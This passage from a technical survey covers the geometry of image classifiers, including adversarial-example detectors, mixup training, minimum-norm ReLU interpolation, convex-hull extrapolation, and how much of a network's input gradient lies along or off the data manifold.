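| Fast gradient sign | 69.8 | 99.6 | 67.3 | 99.5 |
| DeepFool | 91.4 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 89.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 93.7 | 86.8 | 92.9 | 89.0 |

The detector does best against the Carlini–Wagner attack. The paper's explanation is that simple attacks only push an image away from its true class, while the advanced ones also push it toward a particular wrong class, which produces a clearer barrier. The other detectors had the advantage of separate settings for each attack.

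None of these attackers knew about the detector, and constant-confidence paths suggest a way to beat it. An attacker who has the reference image of a golf ball could use it as the source of such a path and an image of a revolver as the target. The resulting image would look like a revolver, be classified as a golf ball and have almost no barrier on the line to the reference image. Nobody seems to have tried this, but I would not rely on the detector against an attacker who knows about it.

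### Do the connections come from training?

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that such paths result mostly from high-dimensional geometry. They optimized random noise until an untrained ResNet18 gave a chosen answer with near certainty, made a second input the same way, and joined the two with a path of four straight pieces along which the loss stayed below 0.001. They conjecture that in a randomly initialized network, two random inputs with similar outputs can almost always be joined by a path along which the outputs stay similar, and that the chance of an exception shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

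The argument borrows from percolation theory, which studies grids whose cells are open or closed at random. Above a critical share of open cells, a single cluster of them spans the grid. The critical share is about 59% in two dimensions, but it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, because each cell has more neighbours. For a network, the cells are cubes of input space so small that the output barely varies within one, and a cube is open if its output is close to the desired value. With thousands of dimensions, even a small share of open cubes would be enough to form a spanning cluster.

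The weak step is the assumption that cubes are open or closed independently of one another. In any continuous network, neighbouring cubes have nearly the same output. Vrabel and colleagues expect this similarity to help, since open cubes then tend to be next to each other, but it can also keep open cubes apart. For example, the function $|x_1|$, which two ReLU units can compute, equals 1 at both $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = -1$. Every path between those points passes through $x_1 = 0$, where the output is 0, however many other dimensions there are. Similarity between neighbours therefore does not guarantee a path, though this example does not refute the conjecture, which concerns random networks.

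In some networks, all inputs that get the same answer provably form one connected region. *Topological properties of basins of attraction and expressiveness of width bounded neural networks* (2020) restates this theorem by Nguyen and colleagues. It applies to networks in which no layer is wider than the one before, the weight matrices have full rank, and the activation function is continuous, increasing and takes every real value. The theorem holds regardless of training, but it doesn't cover ordinary ReLU networks because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

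Training seems to make the paths straighter. In ResNet18, the average barrier between optimized inputs fell early in training, then levelled off while the differences between pairs grew.

### Training on blends

Ordinary training sets no target for a blend of two images. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed to supply one. Their method draws two training examples at random, along with a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on

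$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the labels, written as lists of probabilities. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog".

Zhang and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network with mixup and one without, then compared them on blends of two training images. The mixup network had smaller input gradients there and less often predicted a class that matched neither image in the blend, so sensitivity between examples depends partly on the training method. Mixup also lowered the test error of a ResNet18 from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100.

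Mixup also changes where the logits are steep. Take two classes, and let $t$ be the share of the second image in the blend. A network that fits the blended labels perfectly gives the first class a probability of $1-t$, which falls at a constant rate. The logit behind it is $\ln\frac{1-t}{t}$, whose slope has the size

$$\frac{1}{t(1-t)}.$$

This slope is 4 at the midpoint and about 101 at $t = 0.01$. The logits are flattest halfway between the examples and steepest next to them, which is the opposite of the "flat near data, steep between" pattern. Real networks fit the blends only approximately, but the calculation shows that accurate classifiers need not follow that pattern.

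Mixup's drawback is that a blend may look like a real example of another class. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, show blends of a handwritten 1 and 5 that look like an 8. Mixup labels such an image "half 1, half 5", although the training set contains similar images labeled 8. They call this conflict manifold intrusion. If a blend of two classes lands exactly on the manifold, no function can satisfy both labels, and the network fits the real data less well. They train a second network to learn which blends to avoid. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes taking the distance between the two examples into account instead.

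Mixup can make a model fit the original data less well even without a collision. In an example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), a quarter of the labels at $x=-1$ and three quarters of those at $x=1$ are positive. A logistic model, which passes $wx+b$ through an S-shaped curve, matches both shares exactly with $b=0$ and $w=\ln 3$. At $x=0.5$, this model gives a probability of 0.634, but the blended labels average 0.625. Similar gaps at other blends push $w$ down, so the model no longer matches the original data. This is less of a problem for more flexible models. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that under mild conditions the best mixup classifier also fits the original examples, but it also gives an example where the classifier doesn't.

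### The rule for a single input

Without mixup, the network and its training determine which of the many functions that fit the data it learns. Theorists have worked out exactly which functions are learned by ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and the smallest weights that can fit the data. Weight decay favours these small-weight solutions.

A single ReLU unit contributes $w_2\max(0, w_1x+b)$ to the output. It bends the function at one point and changes the slope there by $|w_1w_2|$. Its cost, half the sum of its squared weights, is $\tfrac12(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. For a given change of slope, the cost is smallest when $|w_1|=|w_2|$, and then it equals $|w_1w_2|$. The cheapest network is therefore the one whose slope changes least in total. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, prove that the minimum cost of a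 function $f$ is

$$\max\left(\int |f''(x)|\,dx,\; |f'(-\infty)+f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

The integral is the total change of slope. The second term matters only for functions with a strong overall tilt. *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) removes this term by adding an unpenalized straight line, and describes all the functions that pass through a given set of points with the smallest possible penalty.

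Hanin's rule starts by joining neighbouring points with straight lines and noting whether the line bends up or down at each point. Outside the second and the second-to-last point, the network has to follow the straight lines. Between two neighbouring points that bend in opposite directions, it also has to be straight. If both bend the same way, it may curve, within limits. Two sets of four points, at $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$, show the difference:

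| Values at the four points | Slopes between them | Bends at $x=1$ and $x=2$ | Network between $x=1$ and $x=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | up, down | a straight ramp from 0 to 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | up, up | flat at 0, or sagging to as low as −0.5 |

In the second row, extending the outer lines inwards gives a V that reaches −0.5 at $x=1.5$. The V and the flat line both have a total slope change of 2, so they have the same penalty, as does any convex piecewise linear function between them. Savarese and colleagues trained two networks, one with 20 units and one with 100, on the same ten points, and both reached the minimum penalty but computed different functions.

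The first row resembles two examples of one class followed by two of another. Suppose that the network instead stayed at 0 until $x=1.4$, rose to 1 by $x=1.6$ and stayed there. The slope would change by 5 twice, for a total of 10 instead of 2, so this rule penalises a sudden step five times as much as a ramp. Hanin also proves that the functions with the smallest total change in slope are nowhere steeper than the steepest straight line between neighbouring points, but leaves open whether gradient descent generally finds these functions.

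### Why the rule does not carry over to images

When the input is a single number, every point between two examples has one nearest example on each side, so a straight line between them gives it one value. In more dimensions, straight lines between different pairs of examples can give the same point contradictory values. For example, if two opposite corners of a square have the value 0 and the other two have the value 1, the centre is halfway between the two 0s and also halfway between the two 1s, so it would have to be both 0 and 1. Mixup has the same conflict when blends of different pairs coincide.

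Bends also become harder to place with more inputs. A ReLU unit with one input bends the function at a point, but a unit with $d$ inputs bends it along a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension $d-1$, so a bend that helps between two photographs extends through the rest of input space too. Savarese and colleagues had conjectured that, in many dimensions, the weight norm needed to represent a function would depend on its second derivatives at each point. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) gives an exact formula that depends instead on the Radon transform, which adds up a function's values over entire hyperplanes. The norm needed for a bend between two images therefore cannot be calculated from the function's values along the line between them alone.

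Image classifiers also differ in that they have many layers and their usual loss sets no fixed target for the logits, which can therefore keep growing during training. The softmax saturation described earlier can also turn a linear change in the logits into a sharp step in the probabilities.

### Do new inputs lie between the training examples?

Everything so far concerns blends of training examples. The convex hull of a training set is the set of all weighted averages of its examples, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so it contains every straight line between two examples. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation as prediction inside the hull and extrapolation as prediction outside it. They argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull.

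A theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball gives the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the earlier ones. As the dimension $d$ grows, this probability approaches 1 if there are more than $2^{d/2}/d$ earlier points and 0 if there are fewer. For $d = 100$ the threshold is about 11 trillion points, while ImageNet has 1.3 million training images.

New points can fall outside the convex hull of the training examples even when the data has a low intrinsic dimension. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, but the hull of training examples on a circle is a polygon, and every new point on the circle lies outside it. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data, which can be large even for a single curve. Balestriero and colleagues also tested the internal representation of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. When they used only 10 of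 its 512 coordinates, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull, but this dropped to 26% with 20 coordinates and 1% with 30.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that earlier work looked at the wrong coordinates. On a circle, for example, a new point lies between two training points if one measures position by angle. To find such coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder on the 128 values in a classifier's last hidden layer. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and in those coordinates the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

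This reply is only partly convincing, because preserving a ten-class classifier's accuracy takes far less information than preserving the images. The compressed coordinates may leave out most of the ways in which a test image is new. Balestriero and colleagues had also warned that compression makes interpolation look more common than it is. They used eight common methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. Each corner of the cube lies outside the hull of the others, but the two-dimensional versions lost this information.

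Bonnasse-Gahot's other finding is more useful. With 16 compressed coordinates, about half of the test images fell inside the hull, so images inside and outside it could be compared. Distance to the nearest training example predicted the classifier's correctness better than hull membership did. This held for most of the networks, with some exceptions among the weakest. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) also uses a graded distance instead of a yes-or-no test, because a prediction just outside the hull may still be trustworthy. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that extrapolation is necessary, but describes its extent in image classification as "significant yet limited".

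The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a network generalizes. For sensitivity, the main consequence is that straight lines between images pass through a region where new photographs hardly ever fall, so a barrier halfway between two photographs is weak evidence about how the network treats a third.

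### Sudden steps or gradual change

Suppose that a network really is flat near its data and steep between them. Its output could still follow very different courses. Let two examples lie at $x=0$ and $x=1$ on the line $y=0$, and consider three functions:

| Function | Size of gradient at the examples | At the midpoint | Output along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x^2-2x^3$ | 0 | 1.5 | rises gradually from 0 to 1 |
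| $\dfrac{x^{20}}{x^{20}+(1-x)^{20}}$ | 0 | 20 | jumps from near 0 to near 1 between $x=0.4$ and $x=0.6$ |
| $4x(1-x)\,y$ | 0 | 1 | stays at 0 |

All three are flat at the examples and steeper between them. The third stays constant along the line between the examples, because all its sensitivity at the midpoint is perpendicular to that line. The size of the input Jacobian includes sensitivity in every direction, so it can be larger at the midpoint even when the output doesn't change between the examples. Larger values between examples than at them therefore don't imply either step-like or smooth interpolation.

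Measured probabilities do look step-like in at least one setting, mostly high or low with little in between. Balasubramanian and colleagues sampled triangles between a source image and two of the look-alikes their algorithm had produced from it. In an ordinary ResNet-50, 51% of the points had a confidence within 0.1 of the source image's, which averaged 0.99. Widening the margin to 0.3 added only 3 percentage points. The average over the triangle was 0.56, so the remaining points must have averaged about 0.2 or less. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, confidence stayed high over more of the triangle, averaging 0.83.

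Because softmax saturates, the logits could change at a constant rate even where the probabilities look flat. Loss curves solve only part of this problem. Where the correct class has a low probability, $-\ln p$ is close to the amount by which its logit trails the largest other logits, so a high barrier reflects a real drop in its logit relative to theirs. Near a confidently classified image, where the claim of flatness applies, the loss is close to 0 whether the logits are flat or steep, so loss curves are least informative there.

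## How much of a network's input gradient points off the manifold?

In the measurements below, 90% to 98% of the squared length of an ordinary network's input gradient at a real image lies in directions normal to the data manifold. But nearly all directions are normal, and the average normal direction affects the output no more than the average tangent direction, and sometimes much less. These measurements compare directions at one data point, whereas the earlier ones compared sensitivity at different points, photographs and blends.

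Write $g$ for the input gradient of one output at a data point, and $P$ for the projection onto the tangent space there. The tangent share is

$$\frac{\|Pg\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The normal share is the fraction of the gradient's squared length that comes from its component perpendicular to the manifold. The network's confidence distorts this share less than it distorts comparisons of sensitivity between different points. With two classes, softmax saturation multiplies the whole gradient by $p_1(1-p_1)$, which cancels out of the ratio.

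### Estimating the tangent space

Computing $g$ and projecting it are easy once $P$ is known. The hard part is finding $P$, and there are three common methods.

Local principal component analysis (PCA) takes the neighbours of a data point, subtracts their mean and keeps the $k$ perpendicular directions in which they vary most. The neighbourhood must be neither too small nor too large. Within a radius $r$, the data spread along the manifold by about $r$, while curvature moves them off the tangent space by an amount that grows like $r^2$. Noise adds a scatter that doesn't shrink with $r$, so it dominates in small neighbourhoods. *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization* (2025) analyses the error in terms of the noise level and the radius. Photographs also have few close neighbours, so *GeoEdit* (2026) generates some. It slightly changes the noise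 from which a diffusion model produces an image, runs the model many times and applies PCA to the results.

An autoencoder gives the tangent directions more directly. Its decoder turns $k$ numbers into an image, and a small change to one of them moves the image in some direction. These $k$ directions are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, and they span the estimated tangent space. They are generally neither perpendicular nor of length 1, so one has to replace them with an orthonormal basis of the same space before computing $P$. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) used this method for the best-known measurements of the tangent share.

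The third method uses the diffusion-model estimator of Stanczuk and colleagues, which gives a basis as well as a dimension. The estimator collects the model's corrections around an image as the columns of a matrix and computes the matrix's singular value decomposition. Directions with large singular values are normal, and those with small ones are tangent. The result depends on the threshold between large and small. *Losing dimensions* (2024) looks for a drop in the ordered singular values. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found the largest gap less reliable than the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

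One can also change the data so that the tangent space doesn't have to be estimated. *Persistent Classification* (2024) projects every MNIST image onto a flat 28-dimensional subspace before training, so that subspace is the tangent space at every point. The projection loses information, and a basic network reaches only 92% accuracy on the projected digits. It also removes the curvature that real data probably have.

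### The chance baseline

Even a gradient that has nothing to do with the data has some tangent share. If all directions are equally likely, its squared length splits on average as that of random noise does, in proportion to the number of directions. With $k$ tangent directions, the expected tangent share is

$$\frac{k}{d}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 3{,}072$. With $k = 26$, the highest of the nearest-neighbour estimates for that dataset, a random gradient has 0.85% of its squared length in the tangent space.

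### Total and per-direction sensitivity

Suppose that a CIFAR-10 network's gradient has a tangent share of 5%. The gradient is then 95% off the manifold, but the other 5% is spread over only 26 directions:

| | Tangent | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the squared gradient | 5% | 95% |
| Number of directions | 26 | 3,046 |
| Average share per direction | 0.192% | 0.031% |
| Slope in the steepest direction, relative to the length of the gradient | 0.22 | 0.97 |

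On average, the squared slope along a tangent direction is about six times that along a normal direction, so the slope is about 2.5 times as large. The network is therefore more sensitive off the manifold in total, but less sensitive per direction. The same holds for any tangent share between 0.85%, the level expected by chance, and 50%. Below 0.85%, normal directions are also more sensitive on average.

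Which comparison matters depends on the change to the input. If independent noise hits every pixel, 95% of the expected squared change in the output comes from the normal part of the noise. If someone takes a random step of fixed length, a tangent step changes the output more. And if someone picks the steepest direction on purpose, the best normal step has more than four times the slope of the best tangent step. (How attackers use such directions is a matter for a later section.)

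The per-direction average can also mislead, because it doesn't describe a typical normal direction. The normal part of a single gradient is one vector, $(I-P)g$. The network can be very steep along that vector, but its slope is exactly zero in the 3,045 normal directions at right angles to it.

### Errors in the dimension and the basis

The experimenter usually chooses $k$. For CIFAR-10, Bordt and colleagues used an autoencoder with 144 latent numbers, and *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) used one with 128. Both are far above the nearest-neighbour estimates of 13 to 26, though these estimates are probably too low.

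If $k$ is too large, some normal directions count as tangent. Suppose the true dimension is 26 and the true tangent share is 5%, but the estimated tangent space has 118 additional, typical normal directions. The measured share rises to 8.7%, while the share expected by chance rises to 4.7% and the squared slope per tangent direction falls from about six times that of a normal direction to about two. The larger measured share alone would wrongly suggest better alignment. If $k = d$, the share is 1 for every gradient. For this reason Bordt and colleagues could not use the best image generators, which need nearly as many latent numbers as there are pixels.

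Curvature can lead to the wrong $k$. A circular arc has a single tangent direction at each point, but PCA needs two components to describe it. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) warns that PCA can count off-manifold directions as on-manifold when the manifold is curved.

If $k$ is too small, the missing tangent directions count as normal. If an estimate finds only 26 of 144 tangent directions, and those 26 are typical, it captures only about 18% of the true tangent share. The per-direction comparison is less affected because the missing directions make up a small part of the estimated normal space.

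The estimated directions may also be tilted. If one leans away from the tangent space by an angle $\theta$, towards a normal direction unrelated to the gradient, the expected squared slope along it is

$$a\cos^2\theta + b\sin^2\theta,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the average squared slopes per tangent and normal direction. At 45 degrees, this is halfway between the two.

If these errors are unrelated to the gradient, they all pull the per-direction ratio towards 1. A measured ratio well above 1 is then probably an underestimate, while a ratio near 1 could come from a bad tangent estimate. Errors related to the gradient can instead push the ratio away from 1. For example, decoders tend to produce smooth images, so their directions may favour smooth patterns in general. A network that responds to smooth patterns would then appear aligned with the manifold, and comparing it with a random vector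 would not reveal the mistake.

### Measurements on ordinarily trained networks

In their cleanest test, Bordt and colleagues used digits whose manifold is known. They trained an autoencoder with ten latent dimensions on MNIST, decoded random latent values into new 32-by-32-pixel digits, and had another network label them. The digits therefore lie on a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. They trained a convolutional network to more than 99% accuracy on these digits and projected its gradients. For CIFAR-10, they used the autoencoder's reconstructions of the real photographs.

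Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured two face-recognition networks, VGG16 and FaceNet, on 64-by-64-pixel images. They took the tangent spaces from the decoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which represents each image of this size with 256 latent numbers.

Both groups report the ratio of lengths, $\|Pg\|/\|g\|$, and compare it with $\sqrt{k/d}$. Squaring their averages gives approximate tangent shares:

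| Data and network | $k$ of $d$ | Reported ratio of lengths | Tangent share | Chance | Squared slope per direction, tangent ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated digits, small convolutional network | 10 of 1,024 | 0.31 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 144 of 3,072 | 0.27 | 7.3% | 4.7% | 1.6 |
| Faces, VGG16 | 256 of 12,288 | 0.15 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.1 |
| Faces, FaceNet | 256 of 12,288 | 0.175 | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.5 |

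The shares are slightly too low, because the average of a squared quantity is at least the square of its average. When 31% of the gradient's length lies in the tangent space, over 90% of its squared length is normal to the manifold, so reporting length instead of squared length makes the alignment look much more substantial.

On the digits, the network clearly favours tangent directions. The other results are harder to interpret. The CIFAR-10 figure comes only from the images in a small user study. For the faces, the decoder was trained on all kinds of pictures, so many of its 256 directions may not correspond to realistic changes of a face. That would move the ratio closer to 1 even if the networks were well aligned with the true manifold. The reported value for the face version of VGG16 is about 0.15, practically the same as the chance level of 0.144.

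Bordt and colleagues write that the mean gradient is significantly better aligned than chance on all six of their datasets. The comparison for chest X-rays is doubtful, because they give a chance level of 0.20 but their own dimensions, 7,168 of 57,344, imply 0.35.

The choice of gradient also matters. Bordt and colleagues take the gradient of the predicted class's logit, but adding the same function to every logit changes this gradient without changing the probabilities. Suppose the data lie on $z=0$ and the two logits are $x+100z$ and $-x+100z$. Each logit's gradient is almost entirely normal to the data manifold, yet the difference between the logits is $2x$, so moving along $z$ never changes the network's answer. The gradients of differences between logits would measure the answer's sensitivity more directly.

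### Heat maps made from gradients

Bordt and colleagues were mainly interested in feature attributions, heat maps that are meant to show which pixels influenced a network's answer. The gradient itself is the simplest one. They compared it with three others:

- Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.
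- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image and multiplies by the difference from that image.

All three had a larger tangent part than the plain gradient on every dataset. On the generated digits, Input × Gradient had a length ratio of 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the gradient. In a study, 30 students preferred the Input × Gradient map to the plain gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, and preferred the gradient in 36. When shown the tangent and normal parts of attributions for the digits, they chose the tangent part as more structured in 580 of 600 cases.

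These results support the claim that the tangent parts of gradients look more meaningful to people. They do not show that the network is less sensitive in normal directions than its gradient suggests, because multiplying or averaging gradients changes the heat map but not the network.

### Perfect accuracy does not force alignment

One might expect a network that classifies every new example correctly to have gradients along the manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove that it need not. For every input dimension above 1, they construct a one-dimensional manifold and a classifier with zero test error such that:

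- at more than 49% of the data points, the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space
- at more than 49%, the gradient is entirely normal to it

The classifier is a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. It separates the classes by the largest possible margin, so training could plausibly favour this solution.

A square loop in the plane illustrates the idea. Suppose the label is positive on the right half and negative on the left, with no points near the border between them. The best classifier depends only on the horizontal coordinate, so its gradient is horizontal everywhere. The gradient is therefore tangent to the loop on the top and bottom sides and normal to it on the left and right sides. The proof uses a longer loop that runs along the edges of a cube in $d$ dimensions, with half of its length parallel to the first coordinate axis.

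The theorem shows what can happen on a specially constructed manifold, so it doesn't tell us the tangent share for photographs. But it does show that the data can determine the gradient in a normal direction. In the earlier example, data on the plane $z=0$ left the slope along $z$ undetermined, whereas data on the square loop determine the horizontal slope, because the horizontal direction is normal to some sides and tangent to others. A large normal share on a curved manifold can therefore come partly from directions that the network learned to use elsewhere on the manifold.

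Peng and colleagues measured the alignment in saved versions of a VGG16 with different test accuracies. It stayed roughly the same across them, which agrees with the theorem.

### Alignment during training

Bordt and colleagues also tracked the gradient on the generated digits during training. Before training, its tangent part was no larger than chance, so the alignment is unlikely to come from the convolutional architecture alone. The tangent part grew rapidly in the first steps, then shrank as the network fitted the labels more closely. Robust training prevents this decline, as a later section describes. The tangent part also rose above chance when the labels were random, so a network can pick up some of the manifold's structure without meaningful labels. Because the measurement is a ratio, it could have declined because the normal part grew faster, even if tangent sensitivity did not fall.

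Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and measured the Jacobian of its output with respect to a hidden layer's activations. This Jacobian became aligned with their manifold, which is the flat subspace spanned by the main principal components of that layer's activations over many images. The result seems to conflict with the earlier ones, but it concerns hidden activations rather than the input gradient and the data manifold.

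They compare the squared share of a gradient in this subspace with the number of components divided by the number of activations, just as the tangent share is compared with $k/d$. By default, they use 512 components for the first layer, which has 16,384 activations, so the share expected by chance is 3.1%. For the last hidden layer, they use 128 components for 1,024 activations, so the share expected by chance is 12.5%. After training, relatively few components accounted for a significant fraction of the Jacobian's squared size. But capturing a given fraction of the Jacobian took substantially more components than capturing the same fraction of the activations, so the network is also sensitive in directions in which its activations vary little.

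The two findings don't conflict, because a gradient can lie in the span of the data and still be normal to the manifold. For example, if the data lie on a circle in three-dimensional space, PCA on the whole dataset finds the plane that contains the circle. But the circle has only one tangent direction at each point, so a gradient that points directly away from the centre lies entirely in that plane and is still normal to the circle. Kang and colleagues' result means that training favours directions in which activations vary across the dataset. Their global components can't show whether these directions are realistic changes for a particular image.

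### Directions that leave the probabilities unchanged

Another line of work starts from the network and asks which input changes have no effect on its answer. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, define the matrix

$$G(x) = \sum_i p_i\,\nabla \log p_i\,(\nabla \log p_i)^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Later papers call it the data information matrix. If $Gv = 0$, a small step along $v$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged to first order. With $C$ classes, $G$ has rank at most $C-1$. A ten-class MNIST network therefore has at least 775 such directions at every image, out of 784.

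Grementieri and Fioresi use the term "noise directions" for input directions along which a network's output hardly changes. When they moved MNIST digits along these directions, the images became unrecognisable to people, but the network still assigned the original class with high confidence. A network can therefore be almost insensitive to some moves off the manifold. Its gradient can still be mostly normal to the manifold, because a few steep normal directions can coexist with hundreds of flat ones.

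The limit on the rank is weak evidence about alignment, because it follows from the number of classes alone and so holds equally for an untrained network. The noise directions also differ from the normal directions. If the manifold has more than nine dimensions, some realistic changes to a digit, such as a change of slant that doesn't make it look like any other digit, must also leave the probabilities unchanged to first order.

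*The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (Novelli, Tron and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noise directions, which leave the probabilities unchanged to first order, are exactly those that leave all differences between logits unchanged. When the network is confident, softmax saturation can shrink its response in the other directions, but it cannot create new noise directions as long as every probability is above zero.

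Grementieri and Fioresi also make the stronger claim that the whole MNIST dataset lies on a single surface of at most nine dimensions, because they found that they could connect any two images by a path that never moves along a noise direction. This is hard to reconcile with the diffusion-based estimates of 66 to 152 dimensions for MNIST digits. *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that an earlier study of such surfaces could not establish how they relate to the data manifold. Nobody in this line of work seems to have measured how much of the sensitive directions lies in an independently estimated tangent space, which a comparison with the tangent shares above would require.

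## Why does training leave off-manifold directions as initialization set them?

Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs to it. If all the inputs lie in a flat subspace, the part of the weight vector perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random initial values. This argument is exact for flat data and plain gradient descent, but holds only partly for curved data, convolutional layers and the Adam optimizer.

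### The linear case

Suppose again that all the data lie on the plane $z=0$, and fit the model $f = ax + by + cz$ by gradient descent on the squared error. With target $g_i$, the error on example $i$ is

$$ax_i + by_i + c\cdot 0 - g_i.$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ is zero, so no training step changes $c$. If the target is $x$, training ends at $x + 5z$ when $c$ starts at 5 and at $x - 40z$ when $c$ starts at −40.

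He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, begin with this case. For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$ with $N$ training examples, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - g_i)\,x_i,$$

which is a weighted sum of training inputs. Let $P$ project onto the subspace that contains the data. Then $(I-P)x_i = 0$ for every example, so the gradient has no part outside the subspace, and $(I-P)w$ keeps its initial value.

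### Hidden ReLU units

The same thing happens in a ReLU network with one hidden layer,

$$N(x) = \sum_i u_i \max(0, w_i^\top x).$$

For an example $x$ with label $y = \pm 1$ and a loss $L$ that depends on $yN(x)$, the gradient with respect to $w_i$ is

$$L'(yN(x))\; y\, u_i\, x$$

if unit $i$ is on, and zero if it is off. Everything in front of $x$ is a number, so each step again adds a multiple of a training input. The choice of labels makes no difference, nor does the length of training or the use of small random batches. Momentum makes no difference either, because it only adds up past gradients. He and colleagues show that the result also holds for the first layer of a deeper ReLU network.

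But frozen weights do not imply a frozen sensitivity. At a data point, the normal part of the input gradient is

$$(I-P)\nabla N(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{on}} u_i\,(I-P)w_i.$$

Training can still change which units are active and the output weights $u_i$. If a network has one active unit and its output weight grows from 1 to 3, the slope along $z$ triples, even though the unit's weight on $z$ hasn't changed.

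He et al. studied this effect in deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without ReLUs in between. Suppose the data lie along one dimension and the initial weights are suitably balanced. Training then shrinks the slope in the unused directions if the network's initial slope along the data is too steep, and increases it if the initial slope along the data has the right sign but is too shallow.

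### A lower bound on the normal gradient

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculate how large the leftover gradient is. They consider the network above with $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden units and no biases. (In this section $m$ counts hidden units and $k$ counts active ones. Earlier, both letters stood for dimensions.) Each first-layer weight starts as Gaussian noise with variance $1/d$. The output weights are $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ with random signs and stay fixed. Gradient descent, with or without random batches, minimizes the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-yN(x)})$ on data arranged in any way within a subspace of dimension $d-\ell$.

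Let $x_0$ be any point in the subspace and $k$ the number of units that are on there. Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$ over the initial weights,

$$\|(I-P)\nabla N(x_0)\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}.$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Rotate the input space so that the data use only the first $d-\ell$ coordinates. This is allowed because Gaussian weights have the same distribution after a rotation.
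2. The last $\ell$ coordinates of each weight vector, written $\hat w_i$, never change. The normal part of the gradient is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over the active units.
3. Which units are active at $x_0$ does not depend on the $\hat w_i$, since they affect neither training nor the output at $x_0$. The sum is therefore a Gaussian vector with $\ell$ coordinates of variance $k/(md)$, and its expected squared length is $k\ell/(md)$.
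4. The squared length of such a vector falls below half its expected value with probability at most $e^{-\ell/16}$.

For data in a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, $\ell = 756$. If half of the units are active, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 756}{2 \times 784}} \approx 0.49,$$

and the chance of a smaller value is below $10^{-20}$. A typical value is about 0.69.

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* judges the size of the leftover gradient by comparing it with the slope along the data. Inputs are typically about $\sqrt{d}$ apart, so if their outputs differ by a moderate amount, the average slope between them is around $1/\sqrt{d}$. Suppose two images have outputs of +5 and −5. With 784 pixels they are about 28 apart, and the average slope is 0.36, not far from the bound of 0.49. With 150,528 values they are about 388 apart and the slope is 0.026, while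 the bound is still about 0.5. The leftover gradient is therefore clearly larger than the slope along the data only when the input has very many dimensions.

The normal sensitivity is also spread over many directions. A typical length of 0.69 over 756 directions means a root-mean-square slope of 0.025 per direction, about the same as before training. The theorem explains why training does not remove the normal sensitivity, but it gives no reason to expect a single normal direction to be steeper than a tangent one.

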